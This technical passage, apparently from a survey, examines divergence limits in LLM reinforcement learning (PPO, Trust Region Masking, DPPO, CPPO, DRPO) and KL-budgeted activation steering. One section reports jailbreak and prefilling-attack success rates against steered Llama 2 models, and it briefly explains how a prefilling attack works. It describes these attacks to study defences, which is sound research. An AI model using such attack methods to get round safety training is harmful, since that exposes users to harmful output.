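Here ε is the largest advantage, the most that one action can raise or lower the expected reward, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The KL is the maximum over all states, and for a language model a state is any preceding text. The proof needs a maximum because the current model may often reach states that the rollout policy rarely visits, and an average over the rollout policy's states gives those states little weight.

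In practice, TRPO limits the mean KL over sampled states rather than the maximum KL used in its guarantee. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 1, C is 39,600, so a maximum KL of 0.01 nats would subtract 396 from the guarantee. A penalty that large would allow only tiny steps, so the researchers replaced it with a hard limit on the KL. Limiting the maximum would require a separate constraint for every state, which they called impractical, so they limited the mean instead, to 0.01 nats in their experiments.

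They could compare the two limits on only one problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart with a policy of six parameters. Limiting the maximum made learning somewhat slower but otherwise had a similar effect to limiting the average. This is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters, but later work still replaces the maximum with an average. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), a method for language models, also starts from a bound with the maximum and enforces a batch average "for tractability".

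Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) later justified limiting the mean itself in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. They proved that an update that keeps the mean KL(current‖rollout) below δ can reduce the expected reward by at most √(2δ) × γε′ / (1 − γ)². This bound still depends on a maximum, because ε′ is the largest expected advantage of the current model's actions at any state. It is also loose, allowing a loss of 1,400 when δ is 0.01, γ is 0.99 and ε′ is 1.

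### What PPO's clipping controls

TRPO is hard to run on large models, so Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (PPO), replaced its KL limit with a simpler rule. For each sampled token, they divide the current model's probability by the rollout policy's to get a ratio r, and maximise the average of

min( r × advantage, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage )

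where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearer end of it. If the token did better than expected, raising its probability improves this score only until the ratio reaches 1.2. If it did worse, lowering its probability helps only until the ratio reaches 0.8.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared clipping with KL penalties on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82, the best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and training with neither averaged −0.39. PPO and its variants, including GRPO, are now the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning.

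Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability ratio above 1.2, but updates for other tokens change the same weights and can still push the ratio past that value. Clipping does nothing to bring it back. It also checks only the token that the rollout policy sampled, out of tens of thousands it could have chosen. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that clipping strictly limits neither the ratio nor any divergence. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) tried to fix this with a KL-based trigger and a term that pushes the ratio back.

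Some of PPO's stability may come from small update steps rather than from clipping. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) removed clipping and found that, with well-chosen, small learning rates, the mean KL between successive policies stayed low on all eight robotics tasks tested.

Language models expose another weakness because most of their tokens have very low probabilities. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two changes. The last two columns below treat all other tokens as one group.

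| Sampled token's probability | Ratio | Within 0.8 to 1.2? | Total variation | KL(rollout‖current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 falls to 0.80 | 0.81 | Yes | 0.19 | 0.18 nats |
| 0.0001 rises to 0.01 | 100 | No | 0.0099 | 0.0095 nats |

PPO lets a token's probability fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a change of 19 percentage points, but stops encouraging a rise from 0.0001 long before it reaches 0.01, a change of only about one point. It therefore restricts the smaller change more tightly, even though the larger one does more to reduce the surrogate's accuracy. The surrogate's error depends on how often the two models choose different tokens, which is what total variation measures.

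For safety, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one may be the better warning, because total variation barely rises when a rare harmful token becomes 100 times as common. A total variation limit of 0.15 at each token would let a one-in-a-million token reach 15% in a single training step.

### Trust Region Masking

Even before an update, the rollout policy and the current model can assign different probabilities to the same token. Developers usually generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two programs round numbers differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, a tiny rounding difference can cause the model to use a different sub-network and change a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001.

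Clipping can make such errors worse. Suppose a token in a bad answer has a probability of 0.001 under the rollout policy and 0.9 under the current model. PPO doesn't clip this case, because a bad token that has become more likely normally needs correcting. The probability ratio therefore multiplies the update by 900, even if the difference comes only from rounding.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* starts from the classical limit on the surrogate's error for a response of T tokens, when rewards lie between 0 and 1:

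error ≤ T × (T − 1) × maximum KL(rollout‖current)

At 4,096 tokens and a maximum of 0.0001 nats, the classical bound is 1,677. The paper calls this vacuous because the reward can't exceed 1. At each position, its improved bounds multiply how much the current model's choice of token can change the expected reward by how far the preceding text has shifted. The classical bound allows that shift to grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the accumulated KL shows that the shift grows at most with the square root of that number, which lowers the bound to 35. If the sequence KL is known to be 0.01 nats, the bound falls to 8.2.

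A developer who also measures total variation can get a tighter limit. If total variation is at most 0.005 at any token and 0.05 over whole responses, the limit is 4.1. The paper describes this as a 409-fold improvement on 1,677, but only the 4.1 uses the total variation measurements. The classical bound falls to 839 when it uses them too. The like-for-like improvements are therefore from 1,677 to 8.2 without total variation and from 839 to 4.1 with it.

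Even 4.1 fails the paper's test, because it exceeds the maximum reward of 1. The guarantee would apply only if the surrogate predicted a gain of more than 4.1, but the reward can rise by at most 1. The 8.2 would fall below 1 at the same sequence KL only if the maximum token divergence were about 0.0000015 nats.

All of this requires a limit on the maximum, and the paper proves that no formula can derive one from a small mean. Suppose the rollout policy reaches one particular context with probability p, the KL there is 1 nat, and the two models agree everywhere else. The sequence KL is then p, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, while the maximum stays at 1 nat.

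The proposed training rule acts on whole responses:

1. Store the rollout policy's full next-token probabilities while it writes each response.
2. Compute KL(rollout‖current) at every position over the full vocabulary.
3. If the largest value exceeds a threshold, leave the whole response out of the update.

Leaving out only the token with large divergence would keep the rest of the response in the update, even though the surrogate is unreliable for the whole response.

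The paper acknowledges that this rule guarantees little. Dropping a response changes neither model, so it doesn't reduce the maximum divergence between them. The bound applies only if every reachable context is within the threshold, and in that case the rule drops nothing. The paper therefore recommends using the share of accepted responses as a diagnostic and keeping it above 70%. A high share is encouraging, but like any sampled maximum, it can miss a rare context with a much larger divergence.

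The rule also drops long responses more often, because they have more chances to exceed the threshold. If each token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it, the rule keeps 95% of 500-token responses but only 45% of 8,000-token ones. The paper proposes variants that score a response by its average instead, which removes most of this bias but weakens the guarantee.

Its experiment compares the maximum and the mean directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO, using separate programs for generation and training. They tracked accuracy on AIME 2025 and the gap between the two programs' log probabilities.

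| Limit on KL(rollout‖current) within a response | Training |
|---|---|
| Maximum 0.05 | Stable |
| Mean 0.001 | Stable |
| Maximum 0.1 | Failed |
| Mean 0.002 | Failed |
| Maximum 0.1 and mean 0.002 | Stable |

PPO's clipping made training less stable. The combined limits worked, which suggests that the maximum removes isolated spikes while the mean removes drift spread over many tokens. But the mean also worked alone at a threshold of 0.001, so a developer doesn't always need the maximum. The experiment covers one model and only two thresholds for each limit. A maximum of 0.05 nats is also 500 times the value in the calculation above, so the theory can't explain why training was stable.

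### How an average can also limit the error

Qi and colleagues prove a limit that uses only average total variation, which seems to conflict with the proof that the mean can't control the maximum. For rewards between −1 and 1, they give two limits on the surrogate's error:

error ≤ 2 × T × (T − 1) × (maximum total variation)²

error ≤ 4 × average total variation, summed over the response

The "average" is over responses. Within each response, the total variations of all the tokens add up.

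Both limits come from the same expression, which multiplies the change at each token by the change in all the text that follows it. One comes from assuming that every remaining token diverges by the maximum. The product then contains two divergences, so the error is quadratic. The other comes from the fact that the total variation of the later text cannot exceed 1. This leaves only the divergence at the token itself, so the error is linear.

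A context with a huge divergence therefore does little harm to the estimate if it is rare enough. The mean doesn't show how large the divergence is in that context, but the linear limit doesn't require that information. *Trust Region Masking* states that all its bounds depend on a maximum, yet its most flexible bound reduces to the same linear limit once the later change reaches its cap of 1.

If the total variation is the same at each of 4,096 tokens, the two limits compare as follows.

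| Total variation at each token | Linear limit | Quadratic limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.6 | 0.34 |
| 0.0005 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| 0.005 | 82 | 839 |

The linear limit is tighter for all but very small divergences, as Qi and colleagues argue. But it can't be used to prove that an update improves the model, only to bound how much worse the model could become. The surrogate's definition caps its predicted gain at twice the summed total variation, and the linear limit subtracts four times that sum, so the result can't be positive.

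The quadratic limit can guarantee improvement because it shrinks faster than the predicted gain. If halving the update halves every divergence, it also roughly halves the predicted gain but quarters the possible error. A small enough update is therefore certain to help whenever the surrogate predicts a gain. The bound from Achiam and colleagues can also guarantee improvement, because it multiplies an average by a maximum and both shrink with the update. An average is enough to limit the damage, but the guarantees of improvement all include a maximum.

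Neither limit is informative at the thresholds developers use. The linear limit falls below 1 only if the total variations of all the tokens in a response add up to less than 0.25, and Qi and colleagues recommend a threshold of about that size for a single token.

### A few updates can cause collapse

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which keeps PPO's structure but replaces the ratio with a divergence. DPPO blocks a token's update only when the divergence at that position exceeds a threshold and the update would move the token's probability further from the rollout policy's.

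Computing the divergence over the full vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so DPPO estimates it from the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, or from the 20 most probable tokens. Neither estimate can exceed the true divergence, and the two worked about equally well.

To test stability, the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should eventually reach 100% accuracy on them, and DPPO came close. Methods with no limit collapsed, even though learning rates for language models are typically as low as one in a million. Small steps alone therefore did not keep training stable, unlike in the robotics experiments.

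The starting point for measuring change also mattered. Many open-source programs recompute the sampled tokens' probabilities with the training software and measure the change from those figures. DPPO collapsed when it was modified to do this. A limit measured from the recomputed probabilities doesn't account for the mismatch between the training software and the software that sampled the tokens. Skipping the recomputation also reduces training compute by about a quarter.

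To find out which updates made training unstable, one experiment used a method with no limit and blocked updates only on tokens that were in worse-than-average answers and had already fallen in probability by at least 0.5. Blocking these updates, which were at most 0.5% of the total, was enough to keep training stable. Blocking only those on tokens that had fallen by at least 0.8 was not enough.

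A mean can miss large changes on a few important tokens. If 0.5% of tokens each move by 0.5 and the rest don't move, the mean total variation is only 0.0025. But the size of the changes alone did not determine whether training was stable, because it remained stable when the researchers did not limit large changes on better-than-average answers. They suspect that heavily penalising tokens the model was confident about damages what it already knows.

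Tight limits on rare tokens also slowed learning. Removing PPO's clipping for tokens with a probability below 10% made a model with 1.7 billion parameters learn much faster. The best results came from removing it for both increases and decreases in probability. Removing it only for increases helped little, and removing it only for decreases gave fast early progress that later reversed as the model's output lost variety.

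DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO in five larger experiments, with models of up to 30 billion parameters. It also reached higher scores from a learned reward model in two RLHF experiments, but it was optimising those scores directly, so they provide little evidence about over-optimisation.

### Budgets that depend on position

DPPO applies the same threshold to every token, however much the response has already drifted. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cumulative Prefix-divergence Policy Optimization (CPPO), which varies the threshold between tokens and takes earlier drift into account.

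A change to an early token can affect all the tokens after it, so CPPO multiplies each token's total variation by a weight that falls steadily from 1 at the start of the response to 0.8 at the end. With a threshold of 0.15, the total variation can reach 0.15 at the first token and about 0.19 at the last.

The cumulative budget limits the weighted divergences added up so far. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the researchers allowed an average of 0.015 per token, plus an initial allowance of 0.15. Ignoring the weights, the token after the first 100 has the following limit:

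| Average total variation so far | Used | Limit on the next token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 0.016 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.020 | 2.0 | None allowed |

The first row stays at 0.15 because unused budget can't raise the limit on a single token. In the last row, CPPO blocks any update that would move the token further from the rollout policy but allows updates that move it back. Because the budget applies at every point in the response, a long, unchanged ending can't offset large early changes, as it could under a limit on the response's mean.

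For models without earlier instruction training, the average divergence was very large at first and then fell quickly. The researchers therefore limited each response's average divergence to the 90th percentile of its token divergences, keeping this limit between a fixed minimum and twice that minimum. This can give a higher limit to a response that has drifted more.

At these settings, CPPO's error bound is up to eight times as tight as DPPO's quadratic bound, but it is still far too loose to be useful. For an 8,000-token response and rewards of at most 1, the bound falls from about 2.9 million with DPPO to 360,000 with CPPO. The experiments are better evidence. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

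| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (ratio clipping) | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Trust Region Masking, maximum | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Trust Region Masking, mean | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

Masking by the mean beat masking by the maximum on every model, and by a wide margin on the largest. Masking by the maximum may have done worse because it discarded too much: it throws away an entire response for one bad token, and the largest model wrote responses of up to 16,000 tokens. The result therefore doesn't show that the maximum is the wrong quantity to watch. DPPO and CPPO also limit individual tokens, but they block only those tokens' updates.

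CPPO beat DPPO by 1.9 to 5.6 points, and the comparison is fair because both used the same divergence estimate and basic threshold. The masking thresholds came from the original paper, and better ones might exist for these models. Each score is also the best a method reached during training on the same problems, which favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates.

In further tests on the smaller models, the position weights and the cumulative budget each beat DPPO on their own, and using both worked best. Shuffling the position-dependent thresholds made results worse, so their order matters. Mao and colleagues also tried the thresholds from the earlier experiment, a maximum of 0.1 and a mean of 0.002. These only matched DPPO when applied as limits on whole responses, but did better inside CPPO's token-by-token budget.

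### Pulling tokens back

Once a token has moved too far, DPPO and CPPO stop pushing it further but don't pull it back. The method that Yao and colleagues propose, Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), replaces the cut-off with a smooth penalty. It multiplies an update that moves a token away from the rollout policy by

1 − (absolute change in the token's probability) / δ

If δ is 0.15, a token that has moved by 0.05 gets two thirds of the normal update, and one that has moved by 0.15 gets none. For a token that has moved by 0.30, the factor is −1, so the update reverses and pushes the token back. For updates that already move towards the rollout policy, the minus sign in the factor becomes a plus, which strengthens them.

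Across six settings, including two with low-precision arithmetic, DRPO matched or beat the best accuracy of the other methods. Most of the benefit seems to come from the pull back, because applying the penalty only beyond DPPO's threshold worked about as well. However, the penalty's strength is unclear. The paper gives DRPO's threshold as 12.5. If that is the δ in the formula, the factor never drops below 0.92, because a probability can't change by more than 1, and so no update reverses.

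These experiments also weaken the case that a limit is always necessary. Training with no limit did well in some settings, and a hard cut-off sometimes made results worse. But in three of the six settings, accuracy without a limit eventually declined, in one case from 25% to 17%.

Ordinary KL and total variation penalties did worse than DRPO. Yao and colleagues attribute this to how each penalty changes the update, which can matter more than the divergence it uses. A KL penalty, for example, makes the update depend on probability ratios again.

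The experiments also compared DRPO with Simple Policy Optimization, an earlier method whose penalty amounts to a weighted chi-squared divergence. When a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, that method's penalty depends on the relative change of 99, while DRPO's depends on the absolute change of 0.0099. This difference matters because low-probability tokens can be common. In one 30-billion-parameter model, tokens with a probability of 1% or less made up 7.8% of all those sampled. Simple Policy Optimization was often unstable, especially with low-precision arithmetic, where rounding alone can produce large probability ratios.

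Chi-squared penalties seemed a good defence against reward over-optimisation because they react strongly to large probability ratios. But when the divergence from the rollout policy is measured token by token, this sensitivity lets noise dominate the update. A developer who wants stable training and protection against rare new behaviour probably needs two limits, one on absolute changes in probability from the rollout policy and one on probability ratios relative to the original model.

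## Steering at a fixed divergence

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations without changing its weights, so drift depends on the vector and its strength rather than building up over thousands of training steps. A developer can use a divergence budget to choose the strength, increasing it until the output probabilities have changed by a set amount.

### How an added vector changes the output

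A model's last step multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix, which gives every token a score called a logit. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. If steering raises one token's logit by 1, the model multiplies that token's probability by about 2.7 and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose a vector raises the logit of "whisky" in the headache example and leaves the other two logits unchanged. If the developer adds the vector just before the last step, doubling its strength doubles the change in the logit.

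| Change in whisky's logit | Whisky's probability | KL(reference‖modified) | KL(modified‖reference) | Square-law estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0070 | 0.0097 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.042 | 0.077 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 36% | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.079 |
| 8 | 97% | 3.3 | 4.3 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 99.999% | 11.2 | 4.6 | 1.3 |

The last column assumes that KL grows with the square of the steering strength. KL is zero without steering and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero and the lowest-order term is the squared one. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for a small vector added just before the last step, KL is about half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the reference probabilities. A vector that raised every logit equally would produce zero variance and zero KL, because the softmax normalization would cancel the change.

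The square law is accurate while the logit changes are well below 1. At a change of 1, KL(modified‖reference) is twice the estimate, and at 4 it is more than twelve times the estimate. Between 8 and 16, both divergences grow more slowly than a square. KL(reference‖modified) still rises by about 1 nat for each further unit of logit change, but KL(modified‖reference) levels off at 4.6 nats, because the model now always writes "whisky" and stronger steering can't change that. In this example, a limit of 5 nats on KL(modified‖reference) would allow any steering strength.

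*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) studies this progression in theory. As the strength rises, tokens unrelated to the target concept start to lose probability while the target tokens are still gaining it. The paper suggests a useful range in which the model favours the target tokens but its probability is not yet concentrated on a few of them.

Most developers add the vector at an earlier layer. Later layers are nonlinear, so the logits need not change in proportion to the vector's strength. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) analyses this case using the first and second derivatives of the logits with respect to the hidden state, and scales the vector to meet a KL limit. The square law can still hold for small vectors. When Sadeghi and Becker steered a Gemma model at a middle layer, a tenfold increase in strength raised the mean KL by a factor of about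 100.

While the square law holds, doubling the strength multiplies the KL at every position by four, so the mean, the 99th percentile and the maximum all rise by the same factor. For one vector on one set of texts, a limit on any of them can therefore be set to give the same strength. The choice of statistic matters when a developer compares two vectors, since one may spread its effect evenly and the other concentrate it on a few tokens. It also matters at high strengths, where the square law fails at some positions before others.

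Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, work out how to divide a fixed KL budget among the steps of a diffusion language model, which refines all the positions of a text together over many steps. If the effect of steering grows in proportion to its strength while the KL grows with the square, the best strength at each step is proportional to the effect of a unit of steering there, divided by the KL it adds. Suppose a unit of steering adds the same KL at two steps but has three times as much effect at one of them. Steering three times as hard at that step gives 12% more total effect, for the same total KL, than steering equally at both. Zhou and colleagues found that attributes form at different times. In one small model, the topic of a text was largely settled within the first 2% of the steps, while sentiment emerged over about 20%. Concentrating the steering on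 the steps when each attribute was forming gave a better balance of control and quality than constant steering.

### A budget for each model and concept

Sadeghi and Becker wanted to know whether the direction that best detects a concept in a model's hidden states is also the best one for steering. They compared 14 directions for each concept, ranging from one tuned for detection to the plain difference between two averages, on a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker proceeded as follows:

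1. Steer along each direction at six strengths, from 2% to 80% of the hidden state's length. Gemma's hidden states are far longer, so its strengths were a tenth of these.
2. At each strength, compute KL(reference‖modified) for the next token after each of 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, and take the mean.
3. Set the budget to the mean KL that the difference between averages produces at a strength of 10%, or 1% for Gemma. This gave six budgets, one for each model and concept, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats.
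4. Measure the steering effect at each strength on separate questions or reviews, for example as the change in the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one.
5. Estimate the effect at exactly the budget by interpolating between the two nearest strengths, using the square root of the KL.

The interpolation uses the square root of the mean KL because it is roughly proportional to the steering strength. If two strengths give mean KLs of 0.001 and 0.004 nats and effects of 0.30 and 0.60, a budget of 0.002 nats is a third of the way between them in KL but 41% of the way in its square root. The estimated effect is therefore 0.42, compared with 0.40 if the interpolation used KL directly.

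At equal KL divergence, the best direction for detecting truthfulness steered 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference between averages. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference between averages. This advantage disappeared in two of the three models when detection and steering used the same texts.

The budget came from one direction at one arbitrary strength, so Sadeghi and Becker also read off the effects at a quarter, half, two times and four times its value. In all six cases the best steering direction stayed in the half of the range nearer the difference between averages. They did this check afterwards on saved results and did not calculate uncertainty. The budgets span a sixteenfold range of KL but only about a fourfold range of strength, and the largest is 0.011 nats. The check therefore supports their ranking for gentle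 steering but does not cover strengths at which text becomes incoherent.

Their paper warns that "equal K need not imply equal disruption of task-specific behavior", where K is the mean KL on the neutral sentences. For example, one of their methods rotates the hidden state towards a concept only when the state already meets a condition, and task text meets that condition more often than neutral text does. K therefore misses some of the disturbance to the task. In the extreme case, a method could change every answer on the task but leave neutral sentences unaffected, and K would be zero.

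Two vectors that produce the same KL can also steer a model by different amounts. Another experiment steered the models towards saying "I don't know" and compared this with a random vector at the same mean KL. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model declined to answer questions that it had previously answered incorrectly and inconsistently.

| Model | Vector for "unknown" | Random vector, same KL |
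|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44 | 7 |
| Qwen | 30 | 9 |
| Gemma | 18 | 1 |

A mean over 200 sentences can also stay low when the model's predictions change a lot on only a few of them. A budget of 0.002 nats on the mean allows a total of 0.4 nats, and a single sentence could account for all of it. The same 200 sentences are too few to set a reliable budget for the tail, because only two of the values lie above the 99th percentile.

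Luo and colleagues search for the right strength using only their neutral prompts, so their results on the behaviour they are testing can't influence the strength or the budget. Their budget of about 0.1 nats is some 50 times Sadeghi and Becker's, which under the square law corresponds to about seven times the strength. A KL of 0.1 nats implies logit changes with a standard deviation of about 0.45, close to where the square law stops being accurate.

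### Training a model to tolerate steering

If a useful strength causes too much drift, a developer can change the model instead of weakening the vector. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, did this with a method called KL-then-steer, which trains a model to give its ordinary answers even while a vector is present:

1. Make a vector from a few sentences about a bad concept, such as crime, and a few about a harmless one, such as tennis. Give it a random strength, positive or negative.
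2. Add the vector while the model processes an ordinary request.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce KL(modified‖reference), where the modified model is the steered one and the reference is the original without steering.
4. Leave the vector out of some training batches, so that the model still works normally without it.

The developer then steers the trained model with a vector that makes it more cautious. Stickland and colleagues found that the training reduced the side effects of steering while mostly preserving its benefits, because the training used ordinary requests, which look very different from jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). The method therefore relies on the same gap that makes a mean KL on ordinary text a weak guarantee. The steered model stays close to the original on common prompts but can still differ from it on rare ones.

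They tested it on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In the prefilling attack below, the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and the model continues it. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations in which GPT-4 scores the quality of the responses out of 10.

| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreak success | Prefilling success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
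| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| Safety training with DPO | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer with DPO | 0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

At a strength of 0.75, KL-then-steer resisted attacks as well as ordinary steering did and lost less quality, but its MT-Bench score was still well below the original model's. At 0.5 it kept almost all its quality, but the success rate of prefilling attacks fell by only four points, or two of the 50 requests. Ordinary safety training without steering resisted both attacks better at the same MT-Bench score. According to the abstract, the best method prevents 44% of jailbreaks, but the last row of the table shows them falling by only a third.

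More encouragingly, one round of training worked for a different kind of vector. When Stickland and colleagues steered the same trained model against agreeing with users, it chose the user's suggested answers less often than the original model did at the same steering strength, and it answered more questions correctly.

Another experiment steered the model only on prompts that a separate classifier flagged as unsafe. The original model with this filter did about as well as KL-then-steer without one. The classifier flagged none of the MT-Bench questions, so the original model answered them without drift, but the classifier flagged only 70% of the attack prompts.

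### Optimising vectors under a KL-based penalty

Entesari and colleagues build the square law into the steering itself. Their method, Minimally Invasive Steering, searches for a good response to a single prompt and optimises a separate vector for each position as it goes:

1. Sample 16 or 32 responses, with all the vectors at zero in the first round.
2. Score each response with a reward model, or with software tests if the task is to write code.
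3. Adjust each position's vector to favour the tokens in better-than-average responses.
4. Pull each vector back in proportion to the slope of the square-law estimate of KL(modified‖reference).
5. Repeat for 16 or 32 rounds and return the best response found.

Penalising the full sequence KL would be harder because changing one token also changes the text that follows it, and estimates of that indirect effect are noisy. The square-law penalty needs only the last matrix and the reference probabilities from the first round. Entesari and colleagues prove that the penalty's slope matches that of the full sequence KL when the vectors are small, but their result doesn't limit the KL when the vectors are large.

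Minimally Invasive Steering was compared with best-of-n sampling from the unsteered model and with AISP, an earlier method that also adds vectors just before the logits. Each method had the same number of samples. Across four models and two tasks, Minimally Invasive Steering had the highest mean reward in five of seven comparisons and tied for the highest in a sixth. The evaluation on open-ended questions used the same reward model that guided the search, so it can't detect over-optimisation.

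The KL was also measured over 100 prompts for one model with 1.2 billion parameters. The figures below are sums of the per-token KL(modified‖reference) over a whole response written by the reference model.

| Method | Reward | Total vector length | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally Invasive Steering | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Penalty on the sampled KL | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
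| Penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best of 256 | 8.89 | None | Not measured |

Vector length is a poor substitute for KL. Vectors without a penalty were 1.4 times as long as those from Minimally Invasive Steering but produced 3.4 times the KL. AISP's vectors were nearly eight times as long but produced only about six times the KL, whereas a square law would predict 60 times if they pointed the same way. Some of that difference must come from direction, but the whisky example would also lead us to expect a shortfall once a vector has pushed some tokens close to certainty.

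Responses could not exceed 512 tokens, so 47.5 nats is at least 0.09 nats per token. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, the best of 256 has a sequence KL of at most 4.5 nats. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Entesari and colleagues measured on the reference model's text, but 47.5 nats is clearly a large divergence for a "minimally invasive" method that raises reward by 0.7. None of the general guarantees about rare behaviour would help at that divergence.

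### What predicts incoherent text

The average strength of a vector only weakly predicts incoherence. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with MERA, which sets the strength from a classifier's output. The table shows the average strength and the perplexity of the resulting text for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Task | In-Distribution Steering: strength | Perplexity | MERA: strength | Perplexity |
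|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.21 | 6.1 | 0.27 | 6.1 |
| Short-term rewards | 0.33 | 4.0 | 0.28 | 3.9 |
| Refusal | 0.12 | 7.9 | 0.28 | 18.1 |

On the refusal task, MERA's output collapsed, in one case into repetitions of the word "Here". Vogels and colleagues attribute this to excessive strength, but MERA steered about equally hard on all three tasks, and their own method steered even harder on the second task without collapsing. In the example they examine most closely, MERA's strength stayed high through successive layers, which an average over layers and tokens doesn't show. MERA may also have been at a disadvantage because its setting came from a spam-detection task.

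Their method limits how unusual the hidden state becomes. It collects hidden states from prompts on which the model already behaves as desired, reduces them to their main dimensions, and measures how far each lies from the centre, allowing for the normal spread in each dimension. The limit is the 95th percentile of those distances. At each token and layer, the method applies the greatest steering strength that keeps the hidden state within the limit. If no strength does, it uses the one that brings the state closest to the limit. Across six models and three open-ended tasks, the method had the best average steering scores. Its perplexity was slightly above that of a weak fixed vector and usually well below MERA's.

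Perplexity needs careful interpretation because it did not correlate with rated fluency in the work by Macocco and colleagues. Part of the reason is that when the reference model scores text that the modified model wrote, the average negative log probability equals KL(modified‖reference) plus the modified model's own entropy, which measures how varied its choices are. A model can therefore drift and still score well if its text becomes monotonous. In the headache example, the reference model's own text scores 0.72 nats per token. A modified model that always answers "water" scores 0.51, which looks better even though its KL has risen from zero to 0.51.

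*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares this kind of score with judged coherence. It steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model one layer at a time and had a second language model rate coherence from 0 to 100. It also measured how probable the unsteered model found the text and how close the text was in meaning to a well-behaved response. The measures largely agreed on the best layers for steering. That supports using them to choose a layer, but agreement between averages doesn't show that any of them can identify individual incoherent responses.

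Coherence scores can miss repetition across turns. In five-turn conversations about honesty, judged coherence stayed close to normal under all three steering methods the paper tested, but a vector of fixed strength made the model repeat itself noticeably more from one turn to the next. The other two methods, which left a token alone when its hidden state already looked honest, caused less repetition. A judge asked about fluency, structure and grammar can rate a response highly even if it repeats an earlier one.

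The behaviour a developer asks for also matters. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) used Auto Steer, a commercial tool that uses a written description to choose which internal features to change, while two Llama models answered exam questions. On the smaller model, average coherence was 4.6 out of 5 with a simple written instruction and 2.2 with steering. It was only 1.4 with steering towards humour, which exam answers normally lack. Simple instructions barely affected coherence, so the target behaviour alone can't explain the loss of coherence under steering.

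Coherence and correct answers had a correlation of about 0.30 across individual responses. This is partly because of the scoring rule. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked a properly marked answer, and incoherent responses often lacked one. They did not measure divergence, so we can't tell from their results whether a KL limit would have caught the worst cases.

Entesari and colleagues measured both KL and a form of coherence, and higher KL did not always come with lower coherence. AISP had about six times the KL of Minimally Invasive Steering on the 1.2-billion-parameter model, but its coherence score in their main experiment was slightly higher, at 0.663 against 0.654. Best-of-n sampling scored 0.671. This test is limited because the score only measures whether a response is close in meaning to its prompt, and it applies to the best response each method found.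 AISP's average reward fell in later rounds, which suggests that its typical responses may have been getting worse.

Training a steering direction is also a harder test of a limit, because optimization can exploit whatever the limit fails to rule out. One developer used gradient descent to train steering directions for honesty, mostly on models of up to 4 billion parameters. The training kept producing directions that scored well but made the model output gibberish. Penalties based on perplexity didn't prevent this, nor did adding an entropy term or limiting KL divergence. A limit on total variation, scaled by the entropy of each token, did prevent it.

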